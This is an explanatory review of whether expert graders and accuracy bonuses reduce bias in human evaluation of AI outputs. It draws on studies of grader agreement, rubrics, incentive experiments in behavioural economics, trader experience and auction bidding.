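# Do expertise and incentives remove bias from human evaluation of AI outputs?

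## What counts as bias when people grade AI outputs?

Human evaluation of AI outputs means having people judge what an AI system produces, such as an answer to a medical question, a summary, a piece of code or a legal memo. Developers rely on it when a computer cannot check the output by itself, which is true of much of what people ask language models to write. A grader is anyone who judges these outputs.

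### The graders and their work

Many graders are crowdworkers, members of the public who do short tasks through an online platform. Others are expert graders, who have professional training in the subject of the output, and demand for them has grown quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, and specialists in condensed matter physics $170, to help train models. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform that researchers have long used to find crowdworkers. The startup Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports, though some of that money goes to new tasks and model answers rather than grading. Developers also hire or reward red-teamers to find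 failures in a system before others do, so red-teamers search for bad outputs instead of judging the ones they are given.

Graders may compare answers or give each one a score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, showed professionals a request from their own occupation with two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and asked them to rank the work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, while a separate group gave yes-or-no verdicts on specific errors, such as whether the answer contained a factual mistake. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most and factual errors lowered it much less, so a single score can hide factual errors.

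Rubrics are meant to fix this by making the criteria explicit. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), distinguishes holistic rubrics, which require one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. Experts often write the rubric and leave a model to apply it, but every score still depends on the experts' judgement about what matters.

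Developers use these judgements in training, where a model learns to produce what graders prefer, and in benchmarks, which compare models with each other or with human professionals. Sometimes one set of judgements serves both purposes. *PRBench* (2025) supplies rubrics from experts in law and finance for evaluation, and notes that other researchers are exploring rubrics as a reward in training. Judgements, especially red-teamers' reports, also inform decisions about release. The same error does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because it not only makes a result inaccurate but also leads the model to produce more of the outputs that graders overrate.

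Most graders receive flat pay, a rate per hour or per task that does not depend on whether their judgements are right. Mercor pays its specialists by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* reports that the median advertised rate for red-teaming and safety work open to US residents was $90 an hour in early December 2026, with platform medians from $50 to $150. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, paid each legal expert $44.10 to $73.50 for a reference answer and rubric, depending on the question's difficulty. Flat pay, even at a high rate, differs from an accuracy bonus, which is extra payment when a judgement matches a known or agreed correct answer.

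### Bias, noise and disagreement about standards

A bias is an error that goes in the same direction on average. If a grader consistently scores polished answers too high, collecting more of that grader's judgements will not cancel the error. Noise is scatter, as when the same grader gives an answer 6 before lunch and 7 after it, and over many repetitions the highs and lows offset each other. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized the distinction in their book *Noise*. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to cancer treatment, states that the mean squared error of a set of judgements equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, so either one can make the judgements inaccurate.

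In that book, a steady difference between two judges counts as noise because it makes the system inconsistent, as when one doctor always draws tumours larger than a colleague does. To work out which errors more judgements can remove, it is more useful to treat a grader's steady leaning as that grader's own bias, because it averages out only if graders with different leanings join the panel.

Graders can also disagree without either making an error. One physician may want an answer to a patient to be short enough to be read, while another wants it to include every warning. Both can apply their standards perfectly and still give different scores, and they will give the same scores if they grade the answer again. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, cites Barbara Plank and Yixin Nie among the researchers who treat disagreement between annotators as signal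 rather than noise. Raw agreement figures cannot distinguish the two. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time in the comparisons that Patwardhan and colleagues collected, and their graders often weighed style, format and relevance along with correctness. For subjective judgements of computer-written text, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a 2019 survey that found kappa values of 0.3 to 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement must be noise and some must come from different standards, but separating them would require repeating the same judgements or asking a sharper question. Calling a judgement biased presupposes a standard it was supposed to meet, so where experts disagree on principle about that standard, it is not clear that there is a correct answer to be biased against.

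### What averaging removes

Once the standard is fixed, a single judgement breaks into four parts:

judgement = true quality + shared bias + the grader's own bias + noise

Shared bias is a bias that most graders on a panel have in common. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of panels and selection procedures, further divides it into a part that every evaluator has and a part that the members of a particular panel share, for instance because they trained alike. Replacing crowdworkers with lawyers therefore removes any biases peculiar to crowdworkers, keeps those that all people have, and may add some that lawyers share.

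Suppose every grader overrates fluent answers by 1 point and has no other bias, and each judgement also has random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging over independent graders divides the noise by the square root of their number, so 25 graders reduce it from 2 points to 0.4. The bias stays at 1 point because every grader makes the same error.

Suppose the panel must choose between a fluent answer whose true quality is 6 and a plain one whose true quality is 6.5. The plain answer should win, but graders rate the fluent one 7 on average, which puts it half a point ahead. If the noise is normally distributed, the panel's chance of choosing wrongly is easy to compute.

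| Graders | Noise in the mean | Bias in the mean | Chance of preferring the worse, fluent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 57% |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 96% |

More graders make the decision worse, because the better answer had been winning a fair number of times through noise, which averaging reduces. The panel's statistics would look better as graders were added, but a standard 95% confidence interval around the mean score of 25 graders would contain the fluent answer's true quality only about 29% of the time, and with 100 graders almost never.

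How much averaging reduces the graders' own biases depends on who is on the panel. If these biases vary between graders with variance σ², and any two members' biases have correlation ρ, then Arbuzov gives the variance of the average over k graders as σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. As the panel grows, this variance approaches ρσ², which is zero only if the biases are uncorrelated. With an assumed, not measured, correlation of 0.9, twelve evaluators reduce bias about as much as 1.1 independent ones would, while their averaged noise drops to 0.29 of one person's.

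Bias distorts a comparison of AI outputs when graders are swayed by a feature that some outputs have and others lack. Common examples are length, fluency, confidence, formatting and citations, which are known as surface features, as distinct from the correctness of the content. A bias that affects all outputs equally does no harm to the comparison. For example, graders who score every answer 1 point too high will still rank the answers correctly.

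### Why agreement does not show that graders are unbiased

Researchers commonly defend a set of human judgements by reporting how well the graders agreed. Agreement is good evidence against noise but little evidence against shared bias, which can even raise it. Suppose that half of the answers in the example are fluent, that fluency is unrelated to quality, and that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Unbiased graders with the same noise would produce scores that correlate at 0.20. The shared preference for fluency raises the correlation to 0.24, so training that removed the preference would lower the graders' agreement.

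Narayanan gives a real example from SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 computer-written summaries of news articles, each rated by three experts and five crowdworkers on four qualities such as coherence and relevance. The crowdworkers look dependable in that one crowdworker's ratings correlate at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, but the crowd's average barely correlates with the experts' average (0.006 to 0.072, depending on the quality rated). The crowd's scores weren't random, since they varied with the article being summarized. But unlike the experts' scores, they did not distinguish between the 16 systems that wrote the summaries.

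As Narayanan says, the data do not show that the experts were right. The two panels also followed different procedures. The experts rated twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement rose from 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, to 0.71 in the second. Discussion of this kind may correct mistakes, but agreement would also have risen if the experts had only moved towards each other's scores.

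Anything that all the graders have seen can bias them in the same direction. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) points out that when several people correct the same AI-written draft label, their agreement may overstate the quality of the result, because the draft influenced all of them. Repeating the analysis without each grader in turn does little to detect a shared bias. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) reports that all four of its raters scored the AI above the human audiologists, and that the result held whichever rater was left out. This shows that the result didn't depend on one unusual rater, but it would also have held if all four favored the AI's writing style. An AI judge isn't an independent check either if it was validated only by its agreement with people, because a model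 that repeats the graders' errors also agrees with them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) attributes this limitation to every test that uses human labels as its reference.

### Three ways to detect a bias

Finding a bias that the whole panel shares requires comparing its grades with something other than the panel's own opinions. The most direct way is to mix known-answer items, which are test cases with an established correct answer, into the ordinary work. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which covers the task of deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing, reports its two annotators' agreement with each other (a kappa of 0.90) separately from their agreement with the known answers. Known answers also let an evaluator compute the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that graders approve.

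The choice of items determines what such a test can detect. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and graders rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But an answer to the wrong question is easy to spot, so this result doesn't show whether graders would notice one false sentence in a fluent, confident answer. To measure a bias towards fluency, an evaluator needs to compare how often graders accept wrong answers that are fluent with how often they accept wrong answers that are not.

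An experiment that varies one irrelevant feature works on the same principle and does not need a correct answer. If two versions of an output differ only in tone, any systematic difference in their scores is bias. Changing only the tone is difficult, however. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Since this could alter the number of real mistakes, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported a higher rate of factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found a lower rate. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers admit that their own checks are imperfect, but a little extra carelessness among the crowdworkers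 would not explain why the two counts moved in opposite directions. This kind of experiment cannot reveal a bias towards a feature that nobody thought to vary.

Later outcomes can sometimes serve as the missing standard. In Arbuzov's version of the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, if selected candidates from one group later do better than the other selected candidates, the selectors probably held that group to a higher bar. A software company could apply the test by shipping every program that its graders score above a fixed mark and counting failures. Among programs that just cleared the mark, if plain-looking ones fail less often than polished ones, the graders have been overrating polish.

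The test is easy to misread. If graders favour fluent answers by 1 point, and true quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 2, then plain answers will be better than fluent ones with the same score by only half a point, because half of the variation in scores is noise. This assumes that the two kinds are equally good on average. If fluent answers are really better by 1 point on average, Arbuzov's formula gives a gap of zero, and the test misses the 1-point bias. Outcomes also take time to observe, and for a poem or a piece of advice there may never be one that anyone can count.

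### Knowledge and effort

Developers who hire experts and pay for accuracy have two separate hopes. The first is that experts' knowledge will reduce bias. A pharmacist can judge whether a drug dose is safe, but a crowdworker who lacks that knowledge has little to go on except how the answer sounds. On this account, bias comes from not knowing enough to judge the answer, and paying graders more will not help if they cannot learn what they need during the task.

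The other hope is that people try harder when they are paid. Graders look for shortcuts, and judging fluency is quicker than checking facts. A bonus might motivate graders to look for errors they could find but otherwise wouldn't bother to check for. Beck and colleagues set out to test this idea by offering a bonus for good performance on a task whose correct answers they knew, reading emissions figures from company reports.

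Expertise and incentives can fail independently. A lawyer paid $400 an hour may know the law but skim the memo, while a layperson offered a bonus may study the same memo for an hour without seeing what is wrong with it. Some biases might also come from neither ignorance nor laziness. A grader who knows the subject and checks carefully may still find the more fluent of two equally correct answers more convincing, without noticing that the fluency influenced them.

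## Does paying people for accuracy remove cognitive biases?

Economists nearly always pay experiment participants according to how well they do, because they assume that people think harder when money depends on it. Psychologists often pay a flat fee or nothing, since they expect volunteers to try anyway and doubt that trying harder always helps. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to catalogue cognitive biases in the 1970s, they used hypothetical questions with no money at stake, so many economists suspected that the errors would disappear if people were paid for correct answers. Experimenters have been testing this idea for decades, and it is also the rationale for paying graders an accuracy bonus.

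### What 74 experiments found

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The effects of financial incentives in experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared paying people for good performance with not doing so, or a high rate of pay with a low one. They included studies they already knew of and every article that varied pay in four leading economics journals between 1990 and 1998. Each study had to vary pay substantially and report enough detail to classify the effect. They acknowledge that the sample is not random and invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay. They also counted results instead of pooling them statistically, so if several small experiments each missed a small real gain, each would be counted as showing no effect.

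The most common result was that pay made no difference to average performance. When pay did help, it was more often because a bonus was introduced than because an existing one was raised. Pay helped people remember things, do clerical work and solve easy problems, and it improved some judgements. Camerer and Hogarth also cite a 1998 meta-analysis by Douglas Jenkins and colleagues, who found 47 studies of pay in applied psychology journals. Of these, 41 measured how much people produced, and most found that pay increased it. Only six measured the quality of the work, and they found weak effects.

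Pay often reduced the scatter in people's answers even when it did not change the average. Julie Irwin and colleagues, for instance, found that higher stakes halved the standard deviation of the values people put on a good but did not change the average. Less scatter is useful in a panel of graders, but it does not change the bias they share. In the earlier example of the fluent answer, a bonus that halved a single grader's noise would raise that grader's chance of preferring the worse answer from 57% to 64%.

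### Effort, cognitive capital and the task

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results by comparing thinking to production, where output depends on labour, equipment and the product. In a judgement task, the labour is mental effort, which payment can increase. The equipment is cognitive capital, which consists mainly of methods such as a formula, a rule of thumb or a way of checking an answer. The task determines which methods a good answer requires and how much effort they take to apply. Extra effort improves the answer only if the person already has a suitable method. People acquire methods over days of mulling or years of education, but a laboratory session lasts one to three hours, so a bonus offered during a session can change little except effort.

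An experiment by Robert Libby and Marlys Lipe shows that the effect of paying for accuracy depends on the task. Participants studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a company, such as a rule that staff deface spoiled cheques and keep them on file. Some received a flat $2. Others earned 10 cents for each control they remembered, with a $5 bonus for the top five people. The group paid for accuracy worked about three minutes longer. They recalled an average of 12.0 controls unprompted, against 9.8 for the flat-pay group, but when asked to pick out the controls from a longer list, they identified 16.3 against 15.8. The incentive helped recall more because people can retrieve more items by searching their memory for longer, whereas looking at a listed item for longer does little to make it familiar.

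Extra effort also doesn't help on tasks that are very easy or very hard. Kahneman and two colleagues had people listen to four digits and repeat them with 0 or 1 added to each. Higher pay made participants' pupils widen, a sign of effort, but they already got 88% right at the low rate and did not improve. William Samuelson and Max Bazerman used a bidding problem whose best bid is notoriously hard to work out, and real money did not help people find it.

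The most direct support for the account comes from Vidya Awasthi and Jamie Pratt, who gave people problems in statistical and economic reasoning. Paying people about $2.40 for each correct answer reduced the overall error rate only from 46% to 41%. The error rate fell from 44% to 21% among people who scored high on a test of a psychological ability called perceptual differentiation, and the others did not improve at all. Awasthi and Pratt measured this ability but could not assign it, so some other difference between the two groups might explain the result.

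The account is loose enough to explain almost any result after the fact. If pay has no effect, the task may have been too easy or too hard, or the volunteers may already have been trying their best. Camerer and Hogarth concede that they have not spelled out the details. The account is more convincing where an experimenter varied both the money and the method.

### When pay makes judgements worse

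In a 1990 study, Robert Ashton had participants predict companies' bond ratings from financial figures and offered some of them a prize of about $120 for being among the best. Among participants with no decision aid, the prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. Others were given an aid, a score calculated for each bond, and averaged 6.38 correct without the prize and 6.04 with it. The aid alone improved performance more than the prize alone, and adding the prize undid part of the aid's benefit. The prize also halved the variance in performance among participants without the aid and nearly doubled it among those with the aid.

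Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen had observed the same thing in 1986. They showed people the grades of 20 students and asked which students had won honours. Participants were given a simple formula that was right 70% of the time and warned that it was hard to beat. Those who received no bonus generally followed the formula and got 66% right. Those who earned 10 cents a prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgement and got 63%. The difference is less than one prediction per person, and a table in Camerer and Hogarth's review gives slightly different percentages, but the paid participants do worse there too. They used their effort to override a method that was better than their own judgement, which is more telling than the size of the loss. A grader with a bonus could make the same mistake with a good rubric. Overriding a bad rubric would be an advantage, but these experiments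 did not test that.

Trying harder can also keep people stuck on a wrong approach. Sam Glucksberg asked people to solve a puzzle that requires finding an unusual use for an ordinary object. When he gave them a helpful visual clue, prizes for speed cut the average time from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. Without the clue, the prizes raised the average time from 7.4 minutes to 11.1 and reduced the number of people who solved the puzzle from 22 to 16.

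The effect of a bonus also depends on how severely it penalizes errors. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) had people make the same kind of decision repeatedly and varied how severely the scoring penalized deviations from the best answer. Paying by score improved performance under lenient scoring and harmed it under severe scoring, apparently because the paid participants experimented more. This result suggests that harsher penalties don't necessarily produce more careful answers.

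Camerer and Hogarth warn that many of the harmful effects are open to methodological objections and encourage others to try to replicate them. Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026), a review of how economists run experiments, adds two cases of harm. In an experiment he ran with Aldo Rustichini, people who were paid a small amount for solving IQ questions did worse than people who were paid nothing, while people who were paid more did better than those paid the small amount. Dan Ariely and colleagues found that very large bonuses could worsen performance in tasks that drew on memory, creativity or motor skill. Neither experiment measured a cognitive bias, so they don't show how very large bonuses affect the errors that Tversky and Kahneman described.

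### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (*Cognitive Biases*, 2023) tested whether paying for accuracy removes biases. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi, where a research budget could buy much larger incentives than in a rich country. Each student worked on two of four biases and answered two questions on each. The first pair of questions carried no bonus. Before the second pair, the experimenters announced that a correct answer could earn either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings, depending on the session. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

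The first bias was base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging a particular case. In one question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who do not. The task is to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 test positive as well. That makes 103 positive results, of which 8 are real cases:

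P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

Someone who neglects the base rate answers 80%. The students also saw a base-rate problem in an easier form, which included a diagram and gave counts of people instead of percentages.

The Wason selection task tests whether people look for evidence that could prove a rule wrong. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, green and brown. To check the rule that every even-numbered card is green on the back, you need to turn over the 8 and the brown card, because an even number behind the brown would break the rule. Many people choose the green card, which cannot break the rule whatever number is on the other side. In an easier version with the same logic, participants enforce a minimum drinking age in a bar and must check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

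Each question in the Cognitive Reflection Test has a tempting wrong answer. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 shillings. The tempting answer is 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120.

In the anchoring task, each student used the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth to generate a number close to either 20 or 80. They then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and gave their own estimate. The instructions told them where the number came from, so they could see that it was unrelated to the quantity they were estimating.

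The small bonus did not make students spend more time on the questions than they had with no bonus. The large one increased response times by 39% over the small one, from 24% more in the anchoring task to 52% more in the easier base-rate problems. The share of correct answers moved much less:

| Task | No bonus | 130 shillings | 13,000 shillings | Largest gain from the bigger bonus that the data allow |
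|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 34% | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, in counts with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Wason task, numbers and colours | 12% | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Wason task, drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two bonuses. Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. Even with a month's income at stake, students got about 40% to 90% of these questions wrong, depending on the task. Anchoring was also about the same with both bonuses. Raising the anchor by 1 raised the average estimate by 0.49 with the small bonus and 0.51 with the large one, so students with a high anchor gave answers roughly 30 points higher than students with a low anchor,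 on a scale from 0 to 100.

These results surprised people who knew the field. Enke and colleagues showed 68 forecasters, 45 of them researchers and the rest Harvard students, how well participants had done without a bonus, and offered $100 for the best predictions of performance with the small and large bonuses. The forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small one and by another 25% with the large one. They correctly predicted that the errors would not disappear, but 56% of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too optimistic.

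### How much weight the Nairobi result can bear

The comparison between the two bonuses is sound because the bonus each student could earn was chosen at random. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because every student answered the unpaid questions first, so practice or fatigue could have hidden an effect of pay or created the appearance of one. The experimenters accepted this to have more people in the two paid groups. They gave everyone in a session the same bonus because the laboratory worried that students would compare their pay. Their standard errors account for each student answering two questions but not for differences between sessions, so the uncertainty may be somewhat larger than the table shows.

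The experiment also does not establish that the Cognitive Reflection Test is the only task on which payment improves performance. The gain on that test is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks. The intervals for the easier base-rate and Wason problems include a gain of the same size. The evidence against an effect is strongest for the abstract versions, where the data exclude improvements of more than 3 or 4 points.

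The students probably didn't overlook the money or doubt that they would get it. About two-thirds of them later remembered the exact amount, and the results were much the same when the analysis included only those students. They may have overrated their answers. Their average confidence was between 4.6 and 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, depending on the task, and it hardly changed with the bonus. People who are sure of a wrong answer have little reason to look for a better one, however much it would earn them. The experiment cannot fully separate overconfidence from the lack of a suitable method, because both would produce similar results.

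The participants were students answering unfamiliar questions, and they did about as well on the Cognitive Reflection Test as people in other countries. An expert grader who knows Bayes' rule might apply the rule if offered a bonus. The effect of the bonus did not vary consistently with the students' grades or intelligence scores, but neither measures professional training. The students also could not learn much during the experiment, because they answered only two questions per bias and had no time to study between the announcement of the bonus and the test. Camerer and Hogarth point out that experiments like this one measure only the short-run effect of pay. Someone who earns a bonus every month can learn the method they lacked by taking a course, practising or asking a colleague.

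### Where pay has reduced bias

Some earlier experiments did find that money weakened anchoring. William Wright and Urton Anderson had people estimate probabilities after seeing a random number and offered prizes to the top 45 of 77. The gap between the estimates of people with high and low anchors fell by about a third, from 0.235 to 0.160. That reduction is close to the limit of what the Nairobi data can rule out, so the two experiments conflict less than their main results suggest. The questions may also explain part of the difference, because a student with no idea how long sunlight takes to reach Jupiter can think for another half-minute without finding any reason to move away from the anchor.

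In David Grether's experiments on probability judgement, paying participants $10 for choosing the more likely event reduced the share of erroneous responses from 12% to 4%. Paid participants came closer to the answers that Bayes' rule gives, but their judgements still departed from it in a similar pattern to those of unpaid participants.

Two meta-analyses have examined whether pay improves scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei (2015), in *Cognitive Reflection Test*, combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants and found no effect. Yechiam and Zeif, in *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection*, included only studies that compared paid and unpaid participants directly. Among these 2,836 people, pay improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations. Direct comparison is more reliable because studies that pay their participants may differ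 from other studies in other ways. The gain is still small. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen paid participant would beat a randomly chosen unpaid one about 56% of the time. *Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, covers economics experiments on pay and performance in general, and it found a weak effect in laboratory experiments after correcting for journals' preference for positive results.

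As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Nairobi experiment. Gneezy, who co-wrote that study, says in his review that systematic evidence on pay and biases remains limited. He mentions that modest pay considerably reduced one bias, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. In contrast, he and his colleagues found in 2025 that higher stakes led people to depart further from standard theory in the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles. However, that result concerns preferences, which are not mistakes in the way that a wrong probability is.

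Researchers who study people working with AI have paid less attention to the question. According to *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), only 12 of 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions discuss the effects of the incentives, and their findings are mixed. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), putting money at stake made participants' answers more accurate only when they could consult an AI.

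### Effort or method

Paying for accuracy works best on errors that people could correct by checking against what they already know. Anyone who adds up the price of the bat and the ball will notice that 10 shillings is wrong. Similarly, a pharmacist who skims an AI answer and misses a dangerous dose could catch it by reading more carefully. A bonus gives people a reason to check, so it is worth trying for such errors, though the gains in the laboratory were modest.

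Other errors persist because people do not know what to do with the extra effort. Across the Nairobi tasks, an additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Rewording the question made a far greater difference. Averaged over all levels of pay, students solved the Wason task 14% of the time when it used numbers and colours and 57% of the time when it used the drinking age. On the base-rate task, presenting the information as counts with a diagram raised correct answers from 11% to 26%. Every student saw both forms in random order, so differences between sessions do not explain these gains. The drinking-age version lets people use a way of checking that they already have. If an AI answer claimed that a positive mammogram meant an 80% chance of cancer, a bonus would probably help few lay graders notice the mistake, while a rubric that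 told them to count the false positives might help many.

Anchoring does not fit either description neatly. The students knew their number was arbitrary, and they thought for longer when more money was at stake, but the number influenced them just as much. They had no formula for disregarding a number they had already seen. Knowing the true answer would presumably help. Practice may also help somewhat where higher pay does not. Camerer and Hogarth estimate from a few experiments that one session of experience improves performance about as much as tripling the pay or more.

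## Do experienced traders and bidders lose their biases?

Camerer and Hogarth estimated the effect of practice from short laboratory sessions. Professional traders and bidders practise for years with real money at stake, and those who keep making expensive mistakes tend to go out of business. If experience and incentives can remove a bias, they should have done so among these professionals. Economists have tested this with two errors, reluctance to part with something one already owns and bidding too much at an auction.

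### Sportscard dealers and the endowment effect

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Jack Knetsch demonstrated it in 1989 by giving some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offering each person a swap. Of those given a mug, 89% kept it, and 90% of those given chocolate kept the chocolate. Any one person who kept a mug may simply have preferred mugs. But if the two groups have the same tastes, and a share p of people prefer the mug, then 1 − p of the mug owners and p of the chocolate owners should swap. Those shares average 50% whatever p is, but only about 10% of people swapped.

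In a 2003 paper, the economist John List reported a similar test at a sportscard show, where dealers and visitors trade collectible cards of athletes. Each participant received one of two pieces of sports memorabilia and could exchange it for the other. Dealers swapped about 45% of the time and ordinary visitors about 23%. People who made six or more trades a month showed no significant endowment effect, and pin collectors showed the same pattern. A year later, List reported that sportscard traders who made eleven or more trades a month were also more willing than others to swap mugs and chocolate bars, so what they had learned carried over to other goods.

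But they may not have learned anything. People who don't mind parting with their possessions probably enjoy trading more and do more of it, so the most active traders could have been free of the bias from the start. List (2011), *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, addressed this problem by assigning experience at random. At a show near Chicago, he recruited 60 visitors who made no trades in a typical month. He gave half of them, chosen by the hour they came to his table, about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia that local dealers would want, plus a ticket in a $500 lottery for every trade they made. The other half got neither. Everyone took the swap test in September and again, with different goods, in December and February.

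| Share who swapped | Encouraged to trade | Not encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| September | 10% | 13% |
| December | 34% | 11% |
| February | 55% | 21% |

By February the gap was 34 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 58. The encouragement very probably had some effect, but with 29 people left in each group, the estimate of its size is imprecise. List also concedes that people he had rewarded for trading may have felt he wanted them to trade. In that case they could have swapped more without valuing their possessions any differently.

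### What the traders had to learn

Traders might become more willing to swap because they become more certain which item they prefer. They might also stop worrying about the exchange itself, such as getting a bad deal or offending whoever gave them the item. Engelmann and Hollard designed an experiment to isolate this worry, with 74 students in Martinique (*A Shock Therapy Against the "Endowment Effect"*, 2009). The students went through three rounds of trading everyday goods such as coffee and rice. In some sessions they could choose whether to trade. In others they had to hand back their item at the end of the round unless they had exchanged it for the other kind. Afterwards each student received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper and, alone with an experimenter, could swap it for the other.

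Of the students who had been free to trade earlier, 31.9% swapped, compared with 46.3% of those who had been forced to trade. The first group showed a clear endowment effect and the second did not, although the evidence that the groups differed is borderline (p = 0.054). Both groups had handled the same goods, so knowing their own tastes better is unlikely to explain the difference. As in List's experiment, the forced group may have concluded that the experimenters approved of trading. Engelmann and Hollard accept this, but point out that wanting to please the experimenter is also a concern about the exchange and is unrelated to the item's worth.

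They suggest that people who can choose their trades avoid the ones that make them uneasy, and so never learn that those trades are harmless. This would explain why the bias seems to take years to wear off in a real market, even though three forced trades nearly removed it in a laboratory. Fréchette (2014) makes the same comparison in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, a review of experiments on people other than ordinary students, and calls market experience "a rather inefficient teacher". He also cites Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler, who reduced or eliminated the endowment effect just by changing the instructions and procedures.

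The endowment effect therefore seems fairly easy to lose. Traders can get used to swapping without learning any new reasoning or judging whether anything is correct. Bidding in an auction is closer to a grader's work, because the bidder must estimate a true value and can get it wrong.

### Why the winner of an auction tends to overpay

An item has a common value if it is worth the same to every bidder, like an oil field that will yield the same amount whoever drills it. Nobody knows the value at the time of the auction, so each bidder relies on an estimate. In *Naturally Occurring Markets and Exogenous Laboratory Experiments*, Harrison and List (2007) gave participants an example in which the item is worth $150 and four bidders have estimates of about $145, $150, $153 and $155. The average of these estimates is within a dollar of the true value. But if everyone bids their own estimate, the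 bidder with the highest one wins and loses $5. If everyone bids $3 less than their estimate to be careful, the same person wins at $152 and still loses $2.

Each bidder's estimate of an item's value is as likely to be too low as too high, but the winning estimate is usually too high, because the bidder who overestimates most tends to win. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bidders who understand it ask what the item is likely to be worth if their estimate is the highest, and bid less than that.

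The necessary correction depends on how far the estimates can be from the truth and on how many people bid. Suppose that N estimates fall at random, and with equal probability, anywhere within ε of the true value V. They divide this range, which is 2ε wide, into N + 1 gaps that are equal on average. The highest estimate is one gap below the top of the range, so its average value is

V + ε − 2ε/(N + 1) = V + ε(N − 1)/(N + 1)

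If estimates are accurate to within $6, bidders in a four-person auction must bid $3.60 below their estimates for the winner to break even on average. With seven bidders, they must bid $4.50 below. Bidders therefore need to make a larger correction when they have more rivals, although many people instinctively bid more aggressively.

### Construction executives in the laboratory

Construction firms compete by offering to do a job for the lowest price, so the winner's curse falls on the firm that underestimates its costs the most. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) compared economics students with five executives from local construction companies, who had worked in the industry for more than 20 years on average. Four people at a time bid to supply an imaginary item whose cost could be anything from $50 to $250. Each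 received a private estimate of the cost, accurate to within $6, $12 or $24. The lowest bidder won and earned the difference between the bid and the actual cost.

| | Students (96 auctions) | Executives (24 auctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per auction | −$0.37 | −$1.01 |
| Average profit if everyone had bid as theory recommends | $5.02 | $5.42 |
| Winning bids too low to break even on average | 66% | 67% |
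| All bids that were this low | 55% | 49% |

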